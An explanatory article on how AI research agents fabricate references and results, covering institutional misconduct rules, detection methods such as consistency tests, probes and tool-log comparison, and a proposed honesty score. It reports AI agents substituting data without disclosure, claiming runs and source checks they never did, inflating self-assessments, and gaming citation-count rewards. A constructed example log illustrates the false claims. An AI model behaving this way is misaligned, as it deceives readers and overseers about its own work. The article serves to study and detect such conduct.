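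A false reference often falls outside the federal definition of fabrication, which is making up data or results. Resnik and Hosseini used to think that invented citations could never qualify. They now think some could, if an AI tool invented the work, the citation functions as data, and the researcher didn't check. Suppose a systematic review reports that five of 100 articles mention a side effect of a drug, and none of the five exists. The citations are the evidence for the finding, so inventing them is inventing data. In most papers a citation gives background or credit, and inventing one would be bad scholarship but not misconduct.

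Their argument is weakest where it moves from "didn't check" to "reckless". They argue that everyone knows AI tools invent citations, so not checking shows indifference. Under the Office's guidance, issued two months later, the test is what the particular researcher knew in the circumstances. In 2026, a user of an ordinary chatbot would struggle to plead ignorance, but a user of a specialised academic search tool has a better excuse. In a small test by the librarian Aaron Tay, none of 100 references from two such tools was fabricated.

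Officials haven't been entirely consistent about what the rule covers. In May, the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2026) warned in reminders written with the Office's staff that presenting nonexistent AI-generated references "overtly as real" could be data fabrication. The warning isn't limited to reviews.

In August the Office issued separate guidance on generative AI. *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, a summary by the consultancy Ankura, reports that an invented citation may fall outside the guidance's definition of fabrication unless the references are themselves data, as in a literature review. This is close to Resnik and Hosseini's position. Committees also can't base a finding on an AI detection tool alone.

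arXiv avoids the question of intent by asking whether the authors checked their work. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced the penalties in a post that FlowingData (2026) reproduces. Everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for it, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". If a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors didn't check a model's output, they face a one-year ban. 404 Media lists Dietterich's examples of such evidence, which include hallucinated references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to make changes to a summary. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept the authors' papers before arXiv will. The scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described that last condition less strictly to CERN Courier (2026). He said it applies in a number of cases and typically ends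 after three such papers.

Sigurðsson presents the policy as enforcing old rules. arXiv usually holds all co-authors jointly responsible, but it exempts people listed without their consent and wouldn't suspend a collaboration of thousands over one member's submission. A co-author who agreed to sign the paper can therefore share the blame for a false reference they never saw.

A chatbot's remark left in a paper is hard to explain if anyone read the paper. A nonexistent reference is less conclusive, because an author who took it from a false Google Scholar entry, like the one Sakai and colleagues found, did check, though not well enough.

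The program chairs of ACL 2026, a leading conference on language technology, rejected more than 100 accepted papers after finding during final checks that they cited nonexistent works. An automated system flagged the citations, and human experts confirmed that they were false. The chairs describe a citation as "a formal assertion of a relationship between works" and apply the same rule whether a person or a language model invented the reference. Authors were responsible for confirming by hand that every source existed. They can resubmit the papers, but only through the normal process.

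The blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) describes a hesitant response from the board of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, after an outside analysis found at least 53 accepted papers with hallucinated references. Some academics think the new penalties are far too harsh. *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026) quotes Professor Jim Miller, who compares one hallucinated reference to driving 3 mph over the speed limit. The comparison fits in one respect, since a speeding ticket doesn't depend on the driver's intent.

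### Why rules for authors don't settle the question for agents

These rules are all for judging people. The National Science Foundation's policy, which NIH quotes, covers misconduct committed "through the use or assistance of other persons, entities, or tools", including AI. It treats the AI system as a means and holds the person who used it responsible for the result. That is a sensible way to protect the scientific record, because authors can check their reference lists and institutions can penalise those who don't. But the rules don't settle what a false reference reveals about the AI system.

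The author and the agent can also be at fault independently of each other. An author who pastes in a chatbot's references without checking them may be reckless, even if the chatbot had no beliefs about them. Another author might use an agent that says it opened and verified every source, then spot-check a few and find them genuine. If the agent's statement is false and it can say so when asked, the agent is the dishonest one, though arXiv could still ban the author.

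Penalties and honesty ratings also have different purposes. A conference may reasonably treat all invented references the same way, because the harm to readers is the same whatever the cause. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent with the next report needs to know the cause. A better search tool may fix the problem if it came from a gap in the agent's notes. But if the agent makes up sources whenever its searches fail and then vouches for them, its other statements about its own work are also in doubt, including those that nobody can easily check.

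Committees' methods for inferring a person's state of mind are more useful here than their penalties. Agents also leave successive drafts and records made at the time, often in more detail than people do. An investigator can check whether the fabrications cluster where searches failed, whether they all favour the report's conclusion, and whether they became more common after the user asked for more sources. The investigator can also rerun the agent from the same point with one thing changed and see whether it still invents the reference, which a committee can't do with a person.

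## Finding out what the agent knew

A fabricated reference looks the same whether the agent misremembered a paper or ignored several failed searches. To tell these cases apart, an investigator can question the agent again, examine its internal activity, read the tool log, or point out the mistake and see what the agent does. All four methods can help, but some separate error from dishonesty better than others.

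### Asking again

Models, like people, can have trouble keeping the details of an invented source straight. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2024), which Rao and colleagues cite, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues had models produce references and then asked them repeatedly, in separate conversations, who had written each one. The models often named different people each time for invented titles, but often named the right people for real ones. The researchers argued that, in this sense, a model can "know" when it is making up a reference.

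A simple way to score such a test is to count how many pairs of answers agree:

consistency = matching pairs of answers / all pairs of answers

Suppose someone asks a model five times who wrote "Citation drift in automated literature reviews". Three answers name Hallberg and Osei, and the other two match neither those three nor each other. Of the ten possible pairs of answers, three match, so the consistency is 0.3. For a famous paper, it should be close to 1. This check doesn't need a database, so it is useful for works that databases cover poorly.

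Xu and colleagues found a similar difference when they repeated whole requests for references. Their stability score reached 0.58 for valid references but no more than 0.23 for invented ones.

Low consistency doesn't prove that a title is invented, though, because a model can remember a title and forget the authors. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine openly available models write 108,000 computer science references from memory. Asked for 15 at a time, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got the title right in 40.2% of its references and the authors right in 13.1%, so at least two thirds of those with a correct title had wrong authors. A test based on authors could therefore flag many real papers as fabricated. It could also miss a widely copied fabrication, such as the article from Elsevier's template, because a model may have learned its authors along with its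 title.

Asking directly whether a reference is real can work even worse. Xu and colleagues had 13 models with web search judge 50 valid and 50 invalid references. The models were right only 38% of the time on average, accepting about 15 of the valid references and rejecting about 23 of the invalid ones. Baidu's ERNIE did best, at 56%, but only by rejecting nearly everything, including 44 valid references. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 27%, and random guessing would almost never do that badly on 100 references.

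Something about the references must have misled the models. The references came from the audit of published papers, in which research assistants had confirmed many valid ones by hand after the automatic search failed. If the valid half of the test came from that group, its references were real papers that are hard to find. In any case, the models were judging references from other people's papers, so the result doesn't show whether a model can recognise references it made up itself.

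A belief test often finds no stable belief about an invented reference. A model may answer that Hallberg and Osei's article exists because the title sounds plausible, but give a different author when asked who wrote it and a different journal when asked where it appeared. Under Ren and colleagues' rule, such conflicting answers mean that the model has no belief and so did not lie. The model may indeed have had no view about the article until it was asked. The wording of the question can also affect the answer. A model may be more likely to treat the article as real when asked "Who wrote this article?", which presupposes that it exists, than when asked "Is this article real?"

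A belief test takes place in a fresh conversation, but whatever a research agent learned from its searches was in the text of the run, not in its training. A fresh copy of the model therefore can't report the failed searches. The investigator should instead restore the text that the model had before it wrote the reference, then ask in neutral words which source gives the figure of one in nine.

If the agent answers "none of them" nearly every time, it had the information and could report it. But it may not have considered the question while it was writing. Similarly, a model that usually rejected an impossible order of court decisions when asked about it produced one in answer to an open question.

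### Signals inside the model

If a model's answers are unreliable, its internal activity might be more informative. As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers. Chen, Quan and colleagues tested whether those numbers differ between right and wrong references. They used a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get an error score.

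Researchers fed finished references back into Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with tags marking the title, authors, venue, year and DOI, and trained a separate probe for each field. No topic appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe couldn't succeed by learning which topics the model handled badly.

They measured the probes by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen wrong field gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three wrong titles score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three right titles score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The wrong title scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

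When researchers tested a probe on the field it was trained on, its AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.92. That is impressive for such a simple method, but not accurate enough to judge a single reference. If the scores of right and wrong titles follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.89 means that a cutoff that wrongly flags 10% of right titles will catch only about two thirds of the wrong ones.

When a probe trained on one citation field was tested on another, its AUC fell to between 0.46 and 0.59. A probe that had learned to spot wrong titles, for example, was almost useless for spotting wrong authors. This suggests that the model has no single internal signal for "I am making this up", the signal that would matter most for honesty. But the model may have such a signal and represent names so differently from titles that a simple probe trained on titles can't detect it in names.

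The probes also can't show that the model registered an error before making it, because they are run on completed references. They may be detecting unfamiliarity. A model is more likely to get the details of an obscure paper wrong, so a signal for unfamiliarity would predict errors well without distinguishing an obscure paper from an invented one.

Chen, Quan and colleagues then tried to change the model's errors. They measured how much each of its 1,769,472 neurons (small units within the layers) contributed to its layer's output, and looked for neurons whose contribution reliably predicted mistakes. They found 224 for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. They then had the model write new references while they either amplified one group fourfold or switched it off. As a control, they switched off randomly chosen neurons.

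| Field | Accuracy with no change | Its neurons amplified fourfold | Its neurons switched off | Random neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 4.7% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 8.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 27.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 31.6% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 38.1% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Amplifying the title neurons made title accuracy collapse, but this may be a sign of general damage. It also cut author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, and the researchers didn't amplify random neurons for comparison. Switching neurons off was more informative, though the effects were much weaker. Accuracy improved noticeably for titles and authors, hardly changed for DOIs, and fell for years and venues. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so the gain for titles amounts to six or seven references.

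The author results also count against the idea that the model knew the right answer and withheld it. If these neurons had been suppressing the correct names, switching them off should have restored many of those names, but more than three quarters of the author lists were still wrong.

Even a perfect error signal wouldn't show that the model knew a reference was fabricated. A blood test can likewise detect an illness before the patient notices anything. To count as knowledge, the signal would have to be something the model could use, for instance to express doubt about the fabricated references when asked. Intent would also require the model to have chosen a reference partly because a reader would believe it. Chen, Quan and colleagues didn't test either condition. Their method also requires access to the model's internals, which only the developer has for most commercial agents.

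### Comparing the report with the tool log

A tool log is much more useful than a probe. The investigator can use it to check whether each reference in the report appears in the pages the agent opened, the search results it received or the notes it had when writing.

| What the log contains | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The agent opened the source, but a detail in the reference is wrong | A copying error or a gap filled from memory |
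| The source appears only in search results | The agent cited it from a record, which is acceptable unless it claims to have read more |
| The reference appears in another component's notes but in no search result or page | The writing component passed on an error |
| No trace of the reference and no relevant search | The agent wrote it from memory, and the work may be real |
| No trace of the reference, and searches for a source failed | The agent had a specific warning and wrote the reference anyway |

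The software that runs the agent must record the searches and page visits, because the model's own account of what it did can be as wrong as its report.

Models do misreport their own work. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a search of stored answers for claims to have run a calculation on a computer and obtained a result. The search flagged 26 answers, and two domain experts confirmed that ten of them described runs that never happened. Answers that only stated an intention to run the calculation, or worked it out by hand, counted as honest. The ten cases don't show how common the behaviour is, especially since the search looked only for certain wording. But the distinction between "I will run this" and "I ran this" applies equally to an agent that says "I read every source in full", because that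 is also a claim about finished work.

The best-known argument for reading logs comes from work on agents that run their own experiments. On 6 May 2026 *Science* reported a talk by the computer scientist Nihar Shah about two such systems, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2. Both had violated research norms, including by making up data, according to the opening of the story, reposted by Library Learning Space (2026). NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* added that the agents might not be honest.

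The study behind the talk supports a narrower claim. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave both systems a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes and secretly corrupted 20% or 30% of the test answers, so no honest method should score much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in 4 of 20 runs. It had often replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or data it had generated itself, and some of its papers didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory generated its own data in one run and used only part of the supplied data in another, and neither paper disclosed it.

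According to its log, Agent Laboratory made the substitution to speed up training or prototyping, which is normal while testing code. The problem is that the paper presented the results as though they came from the full dataset. The log shows that the substitution was a deliberate shortcut, but not that the later omission was deliberate. The component that wrote the paper may have lost track of the substitution.

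Luo and colleagues also measured how much logs help an auditor. They assembled 200 projects for each of four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, training on test data, using misleading measures, and reporting only the best runs. Half of each set had the fault. An AI model judged every project, first from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code.

| Evidence | Faults caught | Sound projects wrongly flagged |
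|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78.3% | 30.0% |

A flag based on the paper alone multiplies the odds of a fault by only 1.06, using the same calculation as for citation checkers. Adding logs and code raises the multiplier to 2.6, a real improvement but still far too weak to prove a fault. The researchers also planted some of the faults, which may have been easier to find than natural ones, and they didn't test logs without code. Checking references against a log should be easier, because it mostly involves matching titles and addresses rather than judging whether an experiment was sound.

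Chen, Zhao and colleagues check individual results in *FABSCORE*. Their tool, FabScore, extracts the numbers and figure labels from an AI-written paper, compares them with the code and any stored results, and runs the code if necessary. It labels any mismatch a fabrication, whatever the cause. Of 6,978 claims in 144 papers, it verified 50.0%, couldn't settle 28.8%, and labelled 21.2% fabricated.

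Six experts reviewed the flags on 30 of the papers and confirmed 142 of 144, a precision of 98.6%. They didn't look for fabrications the tool had missed, but a version of FabScore built on a different AI model found 270 confirmed fabrications in the same papers. If both versions divided the papers into claims in the same way, the first, more precise version caught at most 142 of 270, or 53%. A paper that passes could still contain many false results.

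In FabScore's explanations, some mismatches come from a bug or a wrongly implemented formula, but others look much worse. In 44.6% of the cases where the experiment didn't match its description, the code used simulated or fixed values in place of part of the experiment. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, but its program never measured success and instead added random variation to a starting value of 0.85. Another paper claimed an improvement on real datasets, but its code contained a comment that the data were synthetic and for demonstration.

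That comment is better evidence of knowledge than any mismatch, because whoever wrote it had recorded the truth that the paper contradicts. It isn't clear who wrote it. Both papers were submitted to a conference for AI-written research where people could also contribute, so the agent may not have been solely responsible for the false claim.

Newer agents seem to make a different kind of mistake. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine leading agents write 15 papers each on unsolved scientific problems. The instructions required every number to trace to an entry in the logs. Even so, 114 of the 135 papers failed the integrity check, usually because they described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. The agents had been told the rule, so they didn't break it out of ignorance. But the check was strict, since breaking any one of its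 conditions was enough for a paper to fail.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined those failures by manually tracing 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Signs of outright cheating, such as fixed values in the code, almost never appeared in the official judgments.

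A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files would have accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers in their data. Checking only whether a reference appears in the log has the same flaw. An agent may have opened Hallberg and Osei's article but taken "one in nine" from another page, so the article is in the log but the citation is wrong. The investigator therefore has to match each claim to a particular page. Such a mix-up suggests error rather than dishonesty, since an agent with the right source in its files gains little by naming the wrong one.

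Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that uses the words around a number to identify the result it describes. People judged 78 of the 85 numbers it certified to be traceable. But it certified only 23% of the numbers, and people could trace more than half of the rest. So a failed match between a report and a log is a reason to look further but, like a "not found" result in an existence check, doesn't prove invention.

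Developers could make such comparisons easier. Google Research's *Science One Framework* describes a prototype agent that builds a chain of evidence as it works, so an auditor doesn't have to reconstruct the connections afterwards.

### Responding to correction

An agent's behaviour after someone finds a mistake can also help show what it knew. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker that reports whether an address works and, if it doesn't, whether the Wayback Machine has a copy. Each model answered 435 questions and could check and replace its links over several rounds.

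| Model | Dead links without the checker | Dead links with it | Average rounds of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 4.1 |

The exact final rates are less certain than the improvement. In another tally from the same study, based on all the links each model proposed, 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links appeared to be invented. The checker also couldn't classify 10–20% of the links, often because a site blocked automated visitors, although a closer look at a sample of these found that most were live.

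A smaller model, gpt-5-nano, had the same tool and did much worse. It called the checker but kept proposing links that it had flagged. Forty-eight apparently invented links persisted, some through as many as 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers didn't work.

Incompetence is a more likely explanation than recklessness for what gpt-5-nano did, since a small model may lose track of which links failed or not understand what the flag means. Still, it went ahead after repeated warnings about a specific risk, which looks more reckless than doing so with no warning. To find out which explanation is right, one could stop the model before its final answer and ask which links the checker had rejected. If it can list them correctly and submits them anyway, incompetence becomes harder to believe. It would also be suspicious if the model dropped flagged links that didn't matter and kept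 the ones that supported its conclusion.

The three stronger models could fix bad links once they had a tool for checking them. Their earlier errors shouldn't count as carelessness, because they didn't have the tool at the time. A fair test of care would provide the tool without mentioning it in the instructions, then record whether the agent uses it before claiming its sources are sound.

Good corrections don't prove honesty either, because an agent that cared only about appearing reliable would also replace a link it knew a checker had flagged. Rao and colleagues counted only how many links worked, so a model could have improved its score by replacing an invented address with a real page that doesn't support the claim.

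Agents do worse when they have to find their own mistakes. *Into the Unknown* relaunched each agent up to five times to review and improve its paper. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that 58 of 64 self-assessments were too lenient. An agent that overrates its work may sincerely expect it to pass, so leniency alone is weak evidence of dishonesty.

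Confessions need similar caution. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, while helping to prepare the paper, presented accurate tables alongside three unsupported claims about the paper's design. The model admitted, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine," after the author had noticed inconsistencies, challenged it and checked the source documents.

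This sounds like the model admitting something it knew all along, but it came after the author had challenged its account, and a model can write a convincing confession to fit an accusation. One way to test a confession's value is to tell the agent that a genuine reference is invented and see whether it points to the page it opened or apologises just as readily. If it apologises in both cases, its confessions are worthless as evidence. What the agent does after confessing may be more informative, such as whether it checks its other claims without being asked.

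### One constructed log

Suppose an agent's report cites Hallberg and Osei, who are again inventions, for the claim that automated reviews miscite one source in nine. The log contains these entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02 | Search for error rates in automated reviews; ten results, none with a rate |
| 14:05 | Opens an article about citation errors in reviews written by people |
| 14:11 | Two more searches; nothing relevant |
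| 14:12 | Agent's note: "No source yet for one in nine" |
| 14:30 | Writes the reference to Hallberg and Osei |
| 14:31 | Adds to the report: "I opened and checked every source" |

The log deserves the most weight. Neither Hallberg's name nor Osei's appears in any search result, page or note before 14:30, so the agent didn't copy the reference from a bad record. The note at 14:12 shows that the agent had noticed the gap. The investigator still has to confirm that the note was in the model's context at 14:30.

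The next best evidence comes from restoring that text and asking the agent which source gives the figure of one in nine. Suppose it says in 18 of 20 attempts that it hasn't found one, and when asked at 14:31 which pages it opened, it names only the article from 14:05. The agent can therefore answer both questions truthfully, but its report contradicts those answers. The claim to have opened every source is the clearer case, because it is about the agent's own actions and can't be explained by a half-remembered paper. It is still uncertain whether the agent meant to mislead, since it may add that sentence to every report.

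The third kind of evidence is how the agent responds to correction. If someone points out that the DOI doesn't work and the agent removes the reference and rechecks the others, it is at least capable of care. If it supplies another invented article without searching, that is further evidence of recklessness. But either response comes after the agent gave the original citation, and the accusation may have shaped it.

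A probe comes last because one that reads only the finished reference can't distinguish an error the writing component made from one it copied in good faith. It might well give the DOI a high error score. But suppose the note at 14:12 had instead come from a separate search component and read "Hallberg and Osei 2023: one in nine", followed by the full reference. The writing component would then have copied the error in good faith, though its claim to have opened every source would still be false. The reference would be identical, so the probe would give it the same score. Asking a fresh copy of the model who wrote the article wouldn't distinguish the two cases either, because the copy would have the same information in both.

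## Combining the checks into an honesty score

Investigating one suspicious reference can be slow and can require checking a log and restarting the agent. Comparing two agents means doing this for hundreds of references, then summarising the results in a way that separates error from dishonesty. No published measure appears to do that for citations. The score described here combines published parts in a new way, and nobody has tried it on real agents.

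### Four counts, kept apart

The measure consists of four counts:

- Fabricated references enter the count only after a person has confirmed the result of the existence check.
- Impossible dates are contradictions that remain after a search for earlier versions of the work.
- Unread sources are sources that the agent presents as opened or checked, although its tool log contains no visit to them.
- Disowned references are false references that the agent presented as genuine but rejects in a belief test that restores the text it had at the time.

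The counts of fabricated references and impossible dates measure reliability, since a better search tool could lower both without making the agent more honest. The counts of unread sources and disowned references come from comparing what the agent told the reader with its own log and answers, so they bear on honesty, although neither proves intent. An agent can cite many sources it hasn't read even if all of them exist.

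Honesty can fall as accuracy rises. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that those trained with more computing power were usually more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60). Averaging the two scores would have hidden both trends. The effect may differ in size for ordinary reference lists, where nothing pressures the agent to lie.

The four counts miss real sources that don't support the claims citing them. Shi and colleagues class real citations used out of context as distortion, and found that only three of 50 deception benchmarks test for distortion of any kind. The share of claims supported by their cited sources should therefore appear beside the four counts. That share mostly measures reliability rather than honesty, because an agent can easily misread a page.

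### Two agents with the same error rate

Suppose two agents each write 20 reports with 20 references per report. Each agent opens 340 of its 400 sources. Of the 60 it doesn't open, 24 don't exist. Four of each agent's references have impossible dates, and one of those is also fabricated, so each agent has 27 false references.

Agent A marks 56 of its unopened references "not verified" and states that it opened the rest. Agent B ends every report with "I opened and checked every source".

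| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| References | 400 | 400 |
| Fabricated references | 24 | 24 |
| Impossible dates | 4 | 4 |
| References marked "not verified" | 56 | 0 |
| Unread sources | 4 | 60 |
| Disowned references | 1 | 15 |

The belief test covers only false references that the agent presented as genuine. Agent B has 27 of these. It rejects 15, stands by seven and gives inconsistent answers about five. Agent A has six, because it had already warned the reader about the other 21. It rejects one, stands by three and is inconsistent about two. For both agents, the references they stand by include three real works with impossible dates. These are honest mistakes, because the agents give the same wrong year when asked.

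A score based only on false references would rate both agents at 93.25%. But a reader who skips the marked entries in Agent A's reports will encounter three fabrications in 344 references (0.9%), while a reader of Agent B's reports has no way to avoid a fabrication rate of 6%.

Adding up the four counts doesn't produce a reliable honesty score. The totals put Agent A (33) and Agent B (103) in the right order, but a third agent with 99 fabricated references, all marked "not verified", and four impossible dates would also total 103. That agent fabricates four times as often as Agent B but doesn't mislead anyone about what it checked. The sum also counts some references three times, because Agent B can fabricate a reference, claim to have opened it and then disown it. A buyer choosing between these agents needs the separate counts.

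### References, reports or claims

The result also depends on whether fabrications are counted per reference or per report. Agent B's 24 fabrications are 6% of its references however they are distributed. They affect 20% of its reports if they all fall in four, and 100% if every report contains at least one.

Scoring whole responses, as Naboulsi does, suits readers who will rely on the whole answer, but it penalises models for citing more. In a repeat of the study with 15 model versions, the extra effect of asking post-trained models for sources had an odds ratio of 6.75. This fell to 2.28 after adjusting for the number of citations, so part of the effect came from the models citing more.

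Scoring by claim, as Hirsch and colleagues do, catches sentences that need a source but don't have one, which the other units miss. It takes more work because somebody has to decide which sentences need sources.

Claims about the agent's own work are best counted by statement. Agent B has 60 unread sources but says only once per report that it opened its sources. If each of its 20 reports contains three unread sources, all 20 statements are false. Both counts matter because the number of unread sources measures how much of the evidence nobody checked, while the number of false statements measures how many times the agent misreported its work.

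Errors often cluster within reports, so 400 references don't provide 400 independent pieces of evidence. İlter's 13 fabricated references, for example, were all in four of 50 papers. A standard correction is

effective number = number of references / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *m* is the number of references per report and *ρ* measures how alike references in the same report are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 20 references per report and *ρ* = 0.2, the 400 references are worth about 83 independent ones. The 95% confidence interval for a fabrication rate of 6% then widens from roughly 4–9% to 3–13%.

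Collecting more reports helps more than collecting longer ones. If the same 400 references came from 100 reports with four references each, the interval would be about 4–10%. A tester who doesn't know *ρ* can instead draw many random samples of whole reports, allowing repeats, and see how much the rate varies between samples. Both agents should also get the same tasks, because some topics produce more fabrications than others.

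### References that nobody can settle

Leaving out undecided references understates an agent's fabrication rate if many of them are fabrications. Counting them all as fabrications penalizes an agent for citing reports and theses that databases don't cover. The simplest solution is to calculate the rate both ways and report the range. If 20 more of Agent B's references were undecided, its fabrication rate would be between 6% and 11%.

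Naboulsi's main analysis excluded responses whose citations were all undecided, and a second analysis counted undecided citations as fabricated. In the main analysis, the request for sources raised fabrication by 47.8 points more in post-trained models than in base models. In the second, the difference was 48.4 points. Because the result is similar under both treatments, it is much safer to rely on than one that depends on how undecided citations are handled.

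The number of undecided references can also depend on whether publishers let the checker open their pages. In a set of 6,852 citations, Naboulsi's AI judge couldn't settle 188, and in at least 45 of those cases a website had refused it access. The undecided rate was highest in medicine. An agent that works mainly on medical questions could therefore have more undecided references than an equally careful one that works on computer science.

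A judge's verdicts can also shift during a test. Partway through 31,980 judgments, the share of citations that Naboulsi's judge called fabricated rose from 36.9% to 49.1%, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. The rate stayed high even after the judge returned to its earlier thoroughness, and nobody knows why. If the judge had assessed one agent before the shift and another after it, the second could have looked 12 points worse even if its citations were just as good. Testers should shuffle the agents' references together, hide which agent wrote each one, and have the judge reassess a fixed sample from time to time.

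### Credit for finding nothing

An agent that admits it found no source is more useful than one that invents a source, so it should score higher. But rewarding the admission too much will produce an agent that gives up too easily.

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small search agent on questions that required several facts from Wikipedia. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer 0. When they trained the agent from scratch and gave it only 0.05 points for declining to answer, it declined 99.9% of the time and answered no questions correctly. Declining takes one step, while a successful search takes many, so an untrained agent finds the small, certain reward long before the larger one.

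An agent that had first learned to search from examples did better. When it received 0.20 for declining a question, the share of its answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 64.9%. But it now declined 23.9% of the questions, and the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 55.2% to 48.8%.

Zhang and colleagues then made the reward depend on the question. If *p* is how often an earlier version of the agent answered a question correctly, the best setting paid

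reward for declining = 1 − *p*^0.2

before a further adjustment for how often the agent was declining overall. Declining a question that the earlier version got right half the time earned only about 0.13, while declining one it got right one time in twenty earned about 0.45. With this reward, 66.2% of the agent's answers were right, and correct answers fell only to 52.9% of all questions. It beat the fixed reward of 0.20 on both measures.

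A test of citations can apply the same principle more simply by including tasks for which the tester knows whether a source exists. A third of Naboulsi's 900 questions have no correct citation, so any citation given in answer to them is false. To build these questions, Naboulsi discarded any candidate whose title resembled a real work in any of four databases, and then any that was too close in meaning to the top search results.

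An agent that always reports finding nothing would get every task without a source right, so the test also needs tasks with a known source. The results for the two kinds of task should stay separate. Missing an available source is a reliability failure, but it becomes an honesty problem if the agent says it searched and its log contains no search.

Warnings about particular references need a similar safeguard, because an agent could mark every reference "not verified". Agent A should get credit for its warnings because 37.5% of the references it marked were fabricated, compared with 0.9% of the rest. If the two rates were the same, the warnings would not help readers identify fabricated references, and the agent should get no credit for them.

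### Human review before an accusation

Naboulsi checked 150 citations by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts. Of the 60 sampled citations that the judge had called fabricated, 12 were not. At that rate, about five of 24 flagged references would be wrongly flagged. The error rate was higher among citations that the databases had accepted, where only 12 of 20 proved valid. A reviewer should therefore check every flagged citation and a sample of the accepted ones.

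One reviewer isn't enough. Naboulsi did all the labelling alone and counts this as a limitation. Hirsch and colleagues had two trained graduate students classify each of 50 sentences and a third person settle the disagreements. The students' agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewers also shouldn't know which agent they are assessing, especially when they judge whether "I checked the literature" counts as claiming to have opened a particular paper.

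Sakai and colleagues set a good example with human authors by omitting their names and paper titles from the table of affected papers. A public comparison of agents has to name the products, so the tester should send the developer the flagged references and the logs before publishing. The developer may be able to show that an agent opened a page through a tool the log didn't cover. Without that step, the tester could accuse an agent of lying because of a gap in the log.

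### How training can defeat the checks

Suppose a developer trains an agent to avoid fabricated references, and the agent needs a source for "Automated reviews miscite one source in nine". Instead of inventing a reference to Hallberg and Osei, it can cite a famous article about systematic reviews that doesn't contain the figure, keep the sentence without a citation, or falsely state that a real article on citation errors reports the figure. All three reduce the count of fabricated references. The false claim about a real article is probably the worst for readers, because the reference will pass any existence check.

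The danger is clearest when training rewards the number of citations. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring model on surface features such as the number and format of citations, without data on which were real. It scored the final version of one AI model above its base version in 86% of pairs, even though the final version fabricated more. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, that figure fell to 52%, so the scoring model was rewarding little more than quantity.

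Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward of this kind, which gave points for citations, legal jargon and length but none for being right. On 320 yes-or-no legal questions, citations rose from 0.06 to 0.61 per answer and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Accuracy fell mostly because the model stopped giving the required "Yes" or "No". Its answers had grown to the length limit, so many may have been cut short, and the citation reward can't explain the whole drop.

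The superficial check of citations was of little use. A program extracted 12 case names from one set of answers, and all of them passed the plausibility test, which required only that each party's name have at least three letters. "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times. Sahoo and Shenk recommend rewarding only citations that a case-law database confirms, but they didn't train a model that way.

Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, used a much stricter check. They trained agents to write peer reviews and replies to reviewers, and penalised the whole output if any reference didn't match a paper in the agent's search results. They also penalised duplicates and excessive citation. The reviewing agent's search tool returned only papers from at least 120 days before the conference deadline, which made impossibly dated citations unlikely. The reviewing agent's "hallucination"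 score, where higher is better, rose from −0.82 to 0.86.

That is a large improvement, but the check counts a real paper recalled from memory as a hallucination because it isn't in the log. Some of the improvement may come from agents citing what they found instead of what they remembered. The results table includes no direct measure of whether cited papers support the claims. The reviews did become more similar in meaning to those by human experts, but the similarity score left out the reference lists. An agent could attach a retrieved paper to the wrong claim with little or no loss in score.

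Other designs make it impossible for the model to invent a paper. The model in *ATTRICITE* (2026) has to choose one of the papers it has retrieved, and is rewarded for choosing the one that the original author cited. It can still choose the wrong one.

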